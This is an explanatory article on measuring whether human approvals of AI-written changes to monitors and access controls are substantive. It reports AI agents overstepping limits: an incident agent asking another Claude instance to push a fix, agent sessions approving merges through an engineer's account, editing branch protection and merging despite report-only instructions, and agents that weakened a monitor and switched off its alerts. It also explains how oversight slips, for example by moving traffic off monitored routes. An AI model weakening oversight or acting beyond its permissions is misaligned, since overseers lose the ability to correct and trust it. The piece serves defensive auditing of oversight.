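# Is human approval of AI-written changes to oversight systems substantive? How to measure it

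## What a human approval of an oversight change is supposed to show

In software development, human approval means that a person agrees to a proposed edit before it becomes part of a program that other people use. Software teams adopted the practice long before AI could write code, mainly so that a second engineer would catch the first one's mistakes. At some of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, most edits are now written by AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task over many steps, editing files and running commands as they go. Some of these edits change the software that monitors agents or limits what they can access. A person usually still has to approve such an edit. A company can cite that approval as evidence that humans control the oversight of its AI, but the strength of the evidence depends on what the person did before approving.

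### From a proposed edit to shared code

A software team keeps one authoritative copy of its code, and an agent given a task works on a separate copy. When the agent finishes, it submits a proposed edit to the code or settings, called a change or pull request, which shows the lines that would be removed and added. The change includes a written description, which the agent often writes too.

Automated tests then run the changed program to check whether it still behaves as expected. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, several AI reviewers also read each change as soon as it arrives, each looking for one narrow kind of problem. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes this arrangement. A human reviewer may read the change next, leave comments, and either send it back or approve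 it. The approval, or sign-off, is the recorded act that lets a change go further. For some files, only approval from a code owner counts, meaning a named person or team responsible for those files. Merging then adds the approved change to the shared code. Ordinary programs usually go through a separate release after that, but settings can take effect sooner because in many set-ups the running systems read them directly from the shared copy.

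People give only some of the approvals in this chain. Clinton writes that Anthropic sorts its code by risk and requires strict human approval for some entire codebases. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge changes, while a log records the reasons for each approval and people read a sample weighted toward the riskier changes. Clinton also describes human engineers as "owning final approval", which is consistent with Claude merging changes only if an engineer can own an approval without always reading the change. Clinton does not say which risk tier the code that monitors agents is in.

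### Two small changes to an oversight system

An oversight system is the software and settings that watch or limit AI agents, such as monitors, logs, alert thresholds and access permissions. OpenAI's *misalignment monitoring* documentation describes one such monitor for outside developers. It checks an application's requests to OpenAI's models and, depending on how those requests arrive, can send an alert or block the conversation from continuing. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss issues and flag legitimate activity, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Human approval is therefore meant to compensate for the monitor's weaknesses. When a person approves a change to a monitor, they also determine how weak that monitor will be.

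The first example is a change to an alert threshold, with invented numbers. A monitor gives every agent session a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and pages an engineer when the score reaches 70. An agent proposes raising the threshold to 85, arguing that most of the pages have been false alarms. To judge the change, a reviewer needs to know how many recent sessions scored between 70 and 84 and what the agents were doing in them. The edit shows only the old and new thresholds, so the reviewer has to look for this information elsewhere.

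The other example concerns a service account, which is a login used by a program rather than a person. Clinton describes a Claude agent that responds when an alert fires at Anthropic. It reads the logs, looks for the cause and sometimes drafts a fix, but cannot put the fix into service. Its account has permission to write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. A change might add a fourth permission, to edit alert settings. That would be one more line in a file, and there may be a good reason for it. The reviewer has to work out what the account could do with all four permissions together, and what it could get other accounts to do. Clinton learned about the second risk after a model upgrade, when the agent, unprompted, messaged another Claude instance that could write code and asked it over Slack to push the fix, an attempt that a human review gate caught.

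An edit can weaken oversight without touching a monitor's files. OpenAI's monitoring covers requests made through its Responses interface but not those made through Chat Completions, where only its other safety checks apply. Moving an application from Responses to Chat Completions therefore removes it from that monitoring, though a reviewer may see only a routine technical change. Counting oversight changes requires sorting edits by their effect as well as by folder.

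### Why faults in these changes stay hidden

When an ordinary edit breaks a checkout page, customers complain and an engineer traces the complaint back to the edit. A bad edit to an oversight system isn't caught this way, because the system itself would have reported the problem. If raising the threshold to 85 was a mistake, the engineer won't hear about the sessions that most needed attention or anything an agent did wrong in them, which could include many more bad edits.

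When a change weakens oversight, usually nothing visibly fails. Tests pass because the program applies the new alert threshold as written. The engineer on call gets fewer pages, which looks like an improvement. A surplus permission can sit unused for months without producing an error. For Anthropic's ordinary code review, Clinton reports that the automated checks now in place would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat site. Anthropic could make that estimate because it could trace past incidents to the bugs that caused them. A team trying to make the same estimate for its alert thresholds would have far fewer incidents to trace, and possibly none.

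Harmful cases are probably rare, too. Most proposals to raise a threshold come from real annoyance with false alarms, and most new permissions serve a real task. A reviewer who approves all of them will be right nearly every time and will seldom learn about the exception. People get better at spotting faults by finding some and by hearing about the ones they missed, and this work offers little of either. (This is an argument from how the work is arranged, not a measured effect.)

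A small change to an oversight system can have high stakes. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) group "weakening oversight of AI agents" with approving a costly training run or deploying a model, as decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. Yet a new alert threshold may go through an ordinary review queue, without the meetings and senior signatures that a costly training run gets. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that a catalog of AI research tasks by the research group Epoch AI includes choosing the next experiment but not relaxing the monitoring of agents.

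A real case already supports this worry. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and switched off its alerts, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

### Four claims behind one approval

An approval on record can support four separate claims:

1. An account recorded the approval.
2. A person made the decision.
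3. That person examined the change well enough to notice a serious fault.
4. A refusal would have stopped the change.

The log shows which account approved the change and when, but little else. Agents can submit approvals too, so an engineer's name beside an approval shows only that the engineer's account was used.

Pistillo and colleagues caution that even when a person gives formal authorization, it "may not guarantee a human decision", because people tend to ratify options that someone else has prepared. In 86% of cases in a trial they cite, participants chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favor. This figure is hard to interpret alone because Pistillo and colleagues do not say how often participants would have chosen that option unaided, and the trial concerned judgment calls in research, not approvals of code. Still, it is a reason to ask where a reviewer's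 opinion came from, as well as whether there was a reviewer.

The hardest claim to establish is that a person examined the change. Substantive review means that a person examined the change well enough to notice a serious fault and could have stopped it. Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. Both definitions depend on what would have happened if the change had been bad, but most changes are sound. Careful and careless reviewers both approve a sound change and leave the same log entry, so nobody can tell them apart from that entry. Anthropic has warned, in a model report quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

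Approval is also supposed to show that the reviewer could have blocked the change. A reviewer may study a change closely and object to it without stopping it. The change may have taken effect before the review began, the agent may resubmit it to a colleague who is more likely to approve it, or an administrator may be able to merge it without approval. In Clinton's story about the incident agent, the reviewer did have the power to block the change, since the fix had to pass human review and did not.

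Examining a change and having the power to refuse it both matter for oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an actor's oversight of AI research and development as the extent to which the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it. By this definition, a reviewer who reads every line but cannot block the merge has little oversight, because they lack control. A reviewer who can block anything but reads nothing also has little oversight, because their control is not informed.

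### How much code there is to approve

By November 2026 Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to a company announcement that Pistillo and colleagues quote. Clinton gives an earlier figure of about 80% and adds that Anthropic's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. These figures don't separate oversight code from other code or measure how much of it a person read.

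OpenAI publishes a different measure, the running time of its agents. It reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The company's November update gave a figure of 5.7. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on that update, gives the starting point as 0.5 and adds that by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

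OpenAI adds up the running time of all the agents, including those that work in parallel, and converts the sum into eight-hour days, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. A figure of 5.7 therefore means 45.6 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, not 5.7 days' worth of finished work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models, so a person or another system has to identify the failed attempts.

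As a result, reviewers have a longer queue and are less familiar with what is in it. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Agents can increase the need by producing more code and more decisions per hour. They can also weaken the oversight, because people who no longer write the code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. Chan and colleagues add that the gap could instead narrow, since automation could free researchers' time for review and agents leave fuller records of their work than people do. But that time is under pressure. Clinton recalls that once most of Anthropic's developers were running several agents each, the team could move only as fast as humans could review code. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around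 80% of their time waiting for human input. Under those conditions, a slow, careful reviewer holds up work, and the delay is easier to see than the benefit.

### Reviewing changes and reviewing transcripts

According to some widely quoted figures, humans at AI companies review less than 0.01% of agent transcripts. These figures don't cover code changes. A transcript, or trajectory, records the commands an agent ran, the files it opened, and the messages it wrote during a session. AI monitors read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones, and people look at some of the flags.

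Pistillo and colleagues, who want governments to set disclosure rules for such matters, use the companies' own reports to calculate what share of AI activity gets reviewed. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories went on to further review. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 a week, at most 0.0001% of the total. The Anthropic figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

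A company could have a person approve every code change but read only one transcript in a million, or it could read many transcripts and let agents approve the changes. A transcript shows how an agent arrived at an edit, including anything it tried and abandoned, while a reviewer of the change may see only the edit and its description. Reading a tiny percentage of transcripts therefore doesn't prove that people approve changes without scrutiny, and requiring human approval of every change doesn't make up for unread transcripts.

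### An example team

Worked examples need numbers, and the following ones are invented. They describe no real company.

| The example team (invented) | |
|---|---|
| Period | 12 weeks |
| Oversight changes, all written by agents | 240 (20 a week) |
| Size of each change | 150 changed lines (36,000 in total) |
| Reviewers | 3 |
| Time set aside for this work | 4 hours a week each (144 hours in total) |
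| Approved | 228 |
| Sent back | 12 (5%) |

The reviewers have 36 minutes for each change if they use all 144 hours. Chan and colleagues would call those hours capacity, and they stress that capacity does not produce oversight by itself. The log establishes only that accounts recorded 228 approvals.

Suppose further that one oversight change in 500 contains a serious fault. The team would then see such a change about once every 25 weeks, and each reviewer, taking a third of the queue, about once every 75. A reviewer who approved everything unread would make the right call 99.8% of the time. How much reassurance the 12 refusals offer depends on the reasons for them. If all 12 were about variable names and formatting, the team could have produced the same totals without anyone looking for a serious fault.

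## Checking which changes were approved, and by whom

The example team's log of 228 approvals covers only changes submitted for review. An engineer can raise an alert threshold in a monitoring service's web console without submitting anything, and the log won't show that an approval is missing. A team therefore needs a full list of the parts of its oversight system before it counts anything. It can then name a person responsible for each part, mark which changes agents wrote, and check every merge against the records.

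### Listing what counts as oversight

The list should include every file, setting and permission that affects what agents can do or what people can see of their work. Many of these sit outside the repository, the store that holds the shared code and its history. GitLab's *Change Management Policy* has about the right breadth: it counts edits to configurations and the creation of new access or roles as changes, alongside new features. For an oversight system, the list might start like this:

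| Part of the oversight system | Where it usually lives | Where an edit leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor code, and the instructions given to an AI monitor | Repository | Pull request |
| Settings that route agents' traffic through the monitor | Repository or cloud settings | Pull request or cloud provider's log |
| Alert thresholds, and who gets the alerts | Repository or a web console | Pull request or the console's log |
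| What the logs keep, and for how long | Cloud settings | Cloud provider's log |
| Agents' permissions and service accounts | Identity system | Identity system's log |
| Rules on who must approve a change | Code-hosting platform | Platform's audit log, if the team can get it |
| Required tests, and scripts that merge changes | Repository | Pull request |

For each row, the team can check where an edit to the setting would be recorded. If it wouldn't be recorded anywhere, the approval figures leave out those edits. The simplest fix is to move the setting into the repository, where every edit becomes a pull request. The US General Services Administration (GSA, 2022) tells its software teams to use version control as the single source for building, testing and deploying, and to document manual and emergency changes. For settings that can't be moved, the team can save a copy every day and compare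 it with the previous day's. Any difference that doesn't match an approved change is an unapproved change.

The rules on approval are easy to forget, but whoever can edit them decides which approvals count, and their history can be hard to recover. Manji (2026), the technical lead of a London startup, had this problem in *Who Approved This?*, a study of his own team's approvals on GitHub, the platform where many companies keep their code. GitHub showed him the current rules but not the earlier ones, and his company's plan gave him no way to retrieve the audit log. He had to piece the history together from the team's change log and saved transcripts of agent sessions.

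### Owners and authors

Each item on the list then needs a code owner. On GitHub, a file in the repository lists the owners of each folder or file, and a separate setting makes their approval compulsory. In its guidance for teams that build software with Claude, Anthropic recommends giving every path an owner and making sure the owners are people. It adds that requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. The file that lists the owners needs a human owner too, since an edit to it can leave a monitor's folder without one. Two owners for each path are safer than one, because the team will be tempted to switch the rule off when a sole owner is on holiday.

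Identifying which changes agents wrote is hard because only some coding agents add a line to each change naming themselves as co-author. Of the 786 merged changes in Manji's study, 229 had such a line. He inferred that agents had prepared another 428 because those came from his own account, where agent sessions did nearly all of the work. Counting only the co-author lines would therefore have found 35% of the 657 changes associated with agents. Manji checked the inference against the transcripts he had and found that a session's command had opened 330 of 342 such changes.

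Another 66 changes from the engineers' accounts had no marker. He labels these "unmarked" rather than human-written, because the engineers also used agents. Any team in this position should do the same, and treat an oversight change as agent-written until evidence shows otherwise.

### The approval test

Every saved version of the code, called a commit or revision, has its own identifier. That makes it possible to ask whether a reviewer approved the version that went in, or an earlier one. Manji's test takes the last commit in a pull request before the merge and checks four conditions:

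1. An account other than the author's approved the change. This must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and it must not have been dismissed.
2. The approval names that last commit.
3. The approval came before the merge.
4. The required check, an automated test that must pass, ran on that same commit. It started and finished before the merge, and it succeeded. If it ran several times, the latest run to start before the merge is the one that counts.

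A merge fails if it misses any condition, and the team records which one. Suppose a reviewer approves a threshold change at 10:00, the agent adds another edit at 10:05, the check passes at 10:12, and the merge follows at 10:15. The log contains an approval, a passing check and a merge in the right order, but the merge fails the second condition because nobody approved the 10:05 edit.

GitHub can enforce these conditions itself through branch protection, a group of settings that block a merge until it meets them. Running the test independently is still worthwhile, because branch protection can't report on merges made while someone had switched it off, or on branches (separate lines of work in the repository) that it never covered. Manji estimates that testing all 786 changes would take about a thousand read-only queries, few enough for a team to run the test on a schedule.

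The test compares accounts, so if an agent can use two people's accounts, it can write a change through one and approve it through the other, and all four conditions will still hold.

### Twelve weeks at a fintech startup

Something close to that happened at Manji's company, Bashi AI, which builds software that reads borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Manji, one of its three engineers, ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. The agents had no accounts of their own and worked through his GitHub account, which could approve changes, merge them and edit branch protection.

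The 786 merges took place between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji set aside 63 routine updates by a dependency bot and applied the test to the other 723:

| Period | Merges | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October: into main | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October: into other branches | 10 | 4 |

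The most common problem in the setup period was a missing or outdated approval. Administrators could merge changes without approval. Of the 391 changes, 264 had no approval from a second account, and another 22 had one for an earlier revision. The required check had passed on 379.

The transition period is more worrying for anyone who relies on such a rule to restrain agents. The team had begun working under the rule, but agent sessions suspended enforcement for individual merges during an emergency security repair, then restored it. Of the 18 merges that failed the test, 14 were approved only afterwards and 4 never were. Four merges also lacked a passing check, because a merge script had read the wrong status and recorded them as passing. Every change to branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, though transcripts would not show changes a person made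 in the web interface. Branch protection limits what agents can do, so these were edits to an oversight system, and the agents made them with the same credentials they used for approvals.

From 3 October, every change merged into main followed the rule. The six failures in that period were on working branches that the rule did not cover. An agent merged seven linked changes there in under a minute, before the checks on six of them had started. This broke none of the team's rules, and the combined change later went into main with a new approval and a passing check. But that approval covered 1,325 changed lines across 56 files, and the record does not show whether the engineer reviewed the combined change as closely as the individual ones.

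All 263 merges passed, but the most important result is that 71 of them (27%) rested only on an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. An engineer's account had approved the other 192. On 57 of the 71, the change also carried agent markers, so an agent had worked on the change and an agent had submitted the approval, but the record showed one person checking another's work.

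### Who decided on the 71

A person may still have decided on those 71 changes. As part of the intended workflow, a session would review an engineer's pull request, confirm that the checks had passed, and approve it through Manji's account. Sometimes the session was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes he had left the decision to the session. He kept no record of which was which, and he describes the 71 as "approvals whose decider cannot be established". Anywhere from 0 to 71 of the changes could therefore have been approved without a human decision.

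The other 192 are not a clean comparison group. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so he couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of their approvals. He asked the two engineers instead, and their answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, were mixed:

| Statement | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| I read and understand every changed line | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewing agents' work takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's | 3 | 4 |
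| I know whether a person or an agent prepared the change | 2 | 3 |

One engineer had agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided what to post. Another looked at the tests the agent had written and watched for needless complexity. Both said review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the edit, such as real data or boundary values.

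The engineers' answers also led Manji to a failure that the approval test can't detect. On 16 October, just after his cutoff, the first engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals. Both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix, which the engineer later submitted separately for one of them. A reviewer who wants a fix made before the merge has to send the change back, because the rule counts an approval regardless of any conditions written with it.

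In another case, the automated check had passed, but a new test failed three of the five times the same engineer ran it. The fourth condition of the approval test can therefore be met by chance.

This evidence comes from one startup with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and manages the two people he surveyed, which may have softened their criticism. He used Claude for some of the analysis and drafting. The product was credit software, so the changes are weak evidence of how people review changes to monitors. The finding about accounts is more reliable than the rates because it depends on how GitHub records approvals, and it would apply wherever agents act through people's logins.

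Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests from public repositories that used any of five AI coding tools. With three of the tools, agents started at least 96% of the work but performed fewer than 0.1% of the merges, which suggests that people kept nearly all the authority. But Chung and Hassan identified agents by GitHub's bot label and by words such as "bot" or "claude" in the login name, so they would have counted every one of Manji's agent-run merges as human. They acknowledge a related limit, that where automation merges a change, the log records who executed the merge but not who decided on it.

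### Making approvals traceable to people

Manji's main recommendation is to give each agent role its own identity on the platform. An agent's actions then appear under its own name, and nobody has to infer authorship from markers. An agent with its own account could still supply the approval that a rule requires, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews.

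The rule that counts approvals has to exclude agents. If the owners file lists only people and a setting requires an owner's approval, agents can still comment on or approve a change, but their approval won't meet the requirement. Agents must also have no access to the owners' credentials, as Anthropic's guidance notes. This is easy to get wrong because an agent with its own account may still be running on an engineer's laptop, in a terminal where the engineer is logged in.

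New commits should cancel earlier approvals. In Manji's last three weeks, GitHub cancelled approvals this way on 84 of 332 pull requests, about a quarter, so edits after approval were routine. The drawback is that reviewers must approve again even when the new commits only bring the branch up to date with main, as many of these did. One engineer described approving an unchanged edit again as "close to zero effort". A team that counts approvals should count these repeat approvals separately from first approvals. GitHub can also require approval from someone other than the person who pushed the latest commit, which covers the case where a reviewer adds an edit and then approves the result.

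Only people should be able to change the protection settings, and a log should record each change with its reason. Written instructions to agents are a poor substitute. In August, one of Manji's sessions merged two changes despite instructions to research and report but take no action. Of the 45 standing corrections the team had written for its agents, 35 had no mechanism to enforce them.

These remedies follow from how GitHub's permissions work, but Manji has no before-and-after results. Three days after his cutoff, agents were still acting through his account. He planned to introduce separate identities before the company's audit.

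A log can't fully establish who made a decision. If an agent writes "approved on the lead's instruction" beside its own action, that is only the agent's claim. Manji argues that a record of a decision counts as evidence only if it arrives through a channel the agent can't use. He adds that a team should define what an approval means. For his first engineer, it meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but not that they had read every line.

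### When GitHub's AI reviewer gives the approval

An approval can also come openly from an AI system. In *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026), GitHub announced that its AI reviewer, Copilot, can submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but that opinion alone doesn't count as an approval. Administrators have to turn on Copilot approvals, and they can limit them to certain file paths. New commits cancel a Copilot approval just as they cancel a person's. The feature was in public preview when GitHub announced it.

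A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. With both features on, AI could both write and approve a change. Manji notes that GitHub has a safeguard for its coding agent on the human side, where approval from the person who requested the work, and so already wants the change to go in, doesn't count toward the required reviews.

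Copilot approvals are easier to audit than the 71 at Bashi AI because they appear under Copilot's name. But they still pass the approval test as written, because Copilot's account is not the author's. To test for human approval, a team also has to check that the approving account is on a list of human accounts. It should also not allow Copilot to approve changes to any path in its oversight inventory.

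### What outside standards require

Two outside standards come up often in this area, and they ask for very different things.

SLSA, a set of security levels for how organizations produce software, has the stricter rules about who must approve changes. At the highest level for source code, its *Source* draft requires two or more "trusted persons" to agree to each change before it enters a protected branch. It defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. The two can be the person who uploads the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final revision, and their approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. Version 1.2 of the published specification, released in November 2025, was the first to include the rules for source code (SLSA, 2025).

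Under this definition, an agent that uploads a change under its own identity isn't a trusted person, so the change needs two human reviewers. If the agent uploads the same change through an engineer's account, the engineer appears to be the uploader and one reviewer seems to be enough. This makes the rule easier to satisfy on paper for a team that hides which changes its agents uploaded.

The draft does let an organization grant a lasting exception to a "trusted robot", such as a bot that imports code or updates dependencies. No one person may be able to influence the robot's identity or codebase, so a coding agent that follows one engineer's instructions would probably not qualify. The draft also requires controls to be continuous, so when one lapses, its record starts again from a new revision. Bashi AI could claim an unbroken record for its approval rule only from 3 October, the day after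 the transition period ended.

Manji's clients cared about the SOC 2 standard. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor assesses how a company controls its systems, and customers use the report to decide whether to trust the company. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under criterion CC8.1, as worded in *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a company should authorize, test, document and approve changes to its software, infrastructure, data and procedures. The accompanying guidance calls for approval before a change takes effect, and for a process to handle emergencies. CC8.1 doesn't set a number of approvers, and it doesn't require that the approver be someone other than the author or that anyone read the code.

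The Institute revised the guidance in 2022, and auditors now put more weight on separating duties. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* takes the revision to mean that nobody should approve or test their own work. But EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) points out that the criteria did not change, and that a company need not meet every point in the guidance. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)* lists four ways to separate duties, and compulsory peer review of code is only one of them. Others include approving each release and keeping developers from releasing their own work.

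A company can therefore receive a favorable SOC 2 report without showing that a person examined any change to a monitor. At Bashi AI, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product by the cutoff. Manji expects an auditor would attribute those approvals to him, and he plans to disclose how they came about. No auditor had assessed his evidence when he wrote.

### Twenty-four approvals at the example team

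Suppose the example team runs the approval test and all 228 of its approved changes pass. The team then lists the credentials that agents could have used during the 12 weeks and finds that 24 of the approvals, or 10.5%, were made with these credentials.

| Statement | Can the team make it? |
|---|---|
| Every merge had an approval from a second account, on the exact revision merged | Yes |
| People submitted at least 204 of the approvals | Yes, if the list of credentials is complete |
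| Agents submitted 24 approvals | No, because an agent that could use a login may not have used it |
| Nobody reviewed those 24 changes | No |
| Reviewers examined the other 204 changes | No |

The team knows less about its 24 approvals than Manji knew about his 71, because his transcripts showed that agent sessions had submitted them. The team may be able to find this out for its own approvals by searching its transcripts. If they show that an agent session submitted 15 of the 24, the team can report 15 approvals submitted by agents and 9 of unknown origin. It still can't report who decided on any of them. Asking the account holders might help with last week's changes, but few people will remember a routine approval from two months ago.

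The small share is only partly reassuring. If one oversight change in 500 contains a serious fault and such faults fall at random, the chance that at least one of the 24 changes is faulty is 1 − (499/500)²⁴, or about 4.7%. That calculation fails if an agent used the credentials to get a particular change approved, because the faulty changes would then be concentrated among the 24.

The team can have people review the 24 changes now, using credentials that agents can't reach. At 36 minutes each, this would take 14.4 hours, slightly more than the three reviewers' combined 12 hours a week. Changes to permissions and approval rules should come first, because a fault there could have affected later approvals. Reviewers can still find and reverse a bad setting, but they can't undo whatever happened while it was live.

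## Measuring the time reviewers spend

Even when a person submitted an approval, the example team doesn't know whether that person read the change. Review time is the easiest evidence of reading to collect, as long as the team measures the right kind of time.

Elapsed time runs from the submission of a change to the end of its review, including waiting. Active review time is the time a person spends examining the change. Suppose an agent submits a change to a monitor at 9:00 on Monday. A reviewer opens it at 15:00, reads for four minutes and posts a question, which the agent answers at once. The reviewer comes back at 11:00 on Tuesday, reads for two more minutes and approves. The elapsed time is just over 26 hours and the active time is six minutes.

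Most published figures on review speed are elapsed times, which don't measure how long a reviewer spent reading. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2022 analysis of eight large open-source projects, where the median time from submission to acceptance was under 24 hours, and a 2018 study of Google, where it was under 4 hours.

### How to record each kind

Code-hosting platforms already record the time of every submission, comment, approval and merge, so elapsed time is easy to calculate. It is more useful when divided into stages. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides it into coding (first commit to submission), pickup (submission to first human review) and review (first human review to merge or closure). The paper excludes bots when identifying the first review, because counting a bot's reply within seconds would make pickup appear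 to take seconds. Bots produced about 38% of the review records in its data.

Active time takes more work to measure. GitHub records when a reviewer submits a review but not when the reviewer opened the change, so a team needs its own review tool or a browser extension to record when the review starts.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform timestamps | Submission, comments, approval, merge | Whether anyone was reading in between |
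| Viewing events | When a reviewer opened the edit, viewed each file and submitted the review | Reading in another program; also counts a tab left open over lunch |
| Sampled self-reports | The reviewer's own estimate, including work outside the review page | Poor memory, and the wish to look careful |

Viewing events work best with a rule for excluding pauses, such as any gap of more than five minutes without scrolling or typing. The cutoff is arbitrary, and it would exclude the six minutes a reviewer spends studying a difficult function without scrolling. The events are also of little use while agents share the engineers' logins, because they don't show whether an engineer or an agent viewed the change.

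Self-reports can capture the work reviewers do outside the edit, which is most of the work in reviewing a change to an alert threshold. For a random one in ten reviews, the team can ask the reviewer within an hour how long the review took and what they looked at besides the edit.

Close tracking can intrude on reviewers' privacy. A record of every scroll and pause also shows when someone took a break, had a slow afternoon or worked more slowly than usual after an illness. In some countries, an employer must consult staff representatives before collecting it. A team can limit the intrusion by tracking only oversight changes, keeping one total time per review and deleting the underlying events after a few weeks. Reporting only team averages gives limited protection in a small team, because a reviewer in a team of three can use their own times to make a good guess at the other two's.

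### Reading speed and faults found

Active time is hard to interpret without some idea of how long a careful review takes. Much of the evidence on this comes from formal inspections, an older practice in which several engineers studied the same code and then met to go through it. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarizes two sets of measurements, from Basili and Perricone (1993) and Russell (1991). Both recorded the share of lines in which inspectors found an error. The last column of the table below shows that share multiplied by the reading speed.

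| Study | Lines per hour | Lines with an error found | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| | 150 | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| | 200 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
| | 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| | 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 |

In Russell's data, inspectors who went five times as fast found about the same number of errors per hour. They covered five times as much code in that time, so if the code was of similar quality, they missed far more errors.

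Later industrial figures also link slower review to finding more defects. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that developers at a company it calls Organization A checked their own code at more than 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects, while colleagues inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68%. Speed doesn't explain the whole difference, because the colleagues were also looking at code they hadn't written.

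The numbers that engineers quote most often come from SmartBear, which sells code-review software and studied reviews at Cisco in the mid-2000s. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that defects found per line fell sharply once reviewers took on more than 200 lines at a time. Reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour did worse than average in 87% of cases. SmartBear had an interest in showing that review needs care and good tools, though its results resemble Russell's.

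All of this evidence is correlational, and part of the correlation probably arises because finding defects takes time. A reviewer who finds a defect stops to confirm it and write it up, so code with many defects will produce slow reviews even if slowness does nothing to reveal them. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) summarizes contrary evidence from Porter and colleagues, who found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, and that varying the review process made almost no difference.

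There is less research on reading speed in modern code review, where one or two people comment through a web tool. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 Chromium OS reviews in which reviewers found a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. Reviewers were more likely to find the defect in reviews that took longer to complete. Developers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss it, which the study attributes to fatigue. But the time to complete a review probably includes waiting, and the busiest reviewers may get the hardest code.

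These studies measured reviews of code that people wrote. Agents' code might take less time to review, because it is usually tidy and comes with a full description. It might also take more, because tidy code lacks the signs of haste that alert a reviewer to a problem, and the reviewer may never have discussed the design with anyone. A team can get a better figure by timing two of its reviewers as they carefully read ten past oversight changes.

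Lines per hour is also a poor measure for some oversight changes. At 300 lines an hour, a one-line change that raises an alert threshold from 70 to 85 gets 12 seconds of review. A team should set a minimum review time for each kind of change alongside any reading speed.

### How many hours the example team needs

Suppose reviewers can carefully review 300 lines an hour, which is generous because *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* gives the usual inspection rate as 100 to 200. The example team's changes have 150 lines each, so each one needs 30 minutes, and all 240 need 120 hours. The reviewers have 144 hours, which leaves 24 hours, or six minutes per change, for looking up logs, writing comments and checking corrections.

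| Reading speed | Time per change | Hours for 240 changes | Hours for 720 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 45 minutes | 180 | 540 |
| 300 lines an hour | 30 minutes | 120 | 360 |
| 750 lines an hour | 12 minutes | 48 | 144 |

At 200 lines an hour the team is already 36 hours short, so whether it has enough time depends on a modest difference in the assumed speed. At three times the volume, the same 144 hours allow 12 minutes per change, which means reviewing 750 lines an hour. At that speed, the fastest in Russell's data, inspectors found errors in 0.8% of lines, compared with 3.7% at a slower speed.

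The calculation doesn't require tracking individual reviewers. Anyone who knows the number of changes, their size and the hours set aside for review can do it, including an outsider. It gives the most time reviewers could have spent on average, though they may have spent much less.

### A company where volume tripled

A threefold rise is realistic. He et al. studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, employs several hundred engineers and doesn't limit their use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within twelve months. The company gave the researchers records of 196,212 changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

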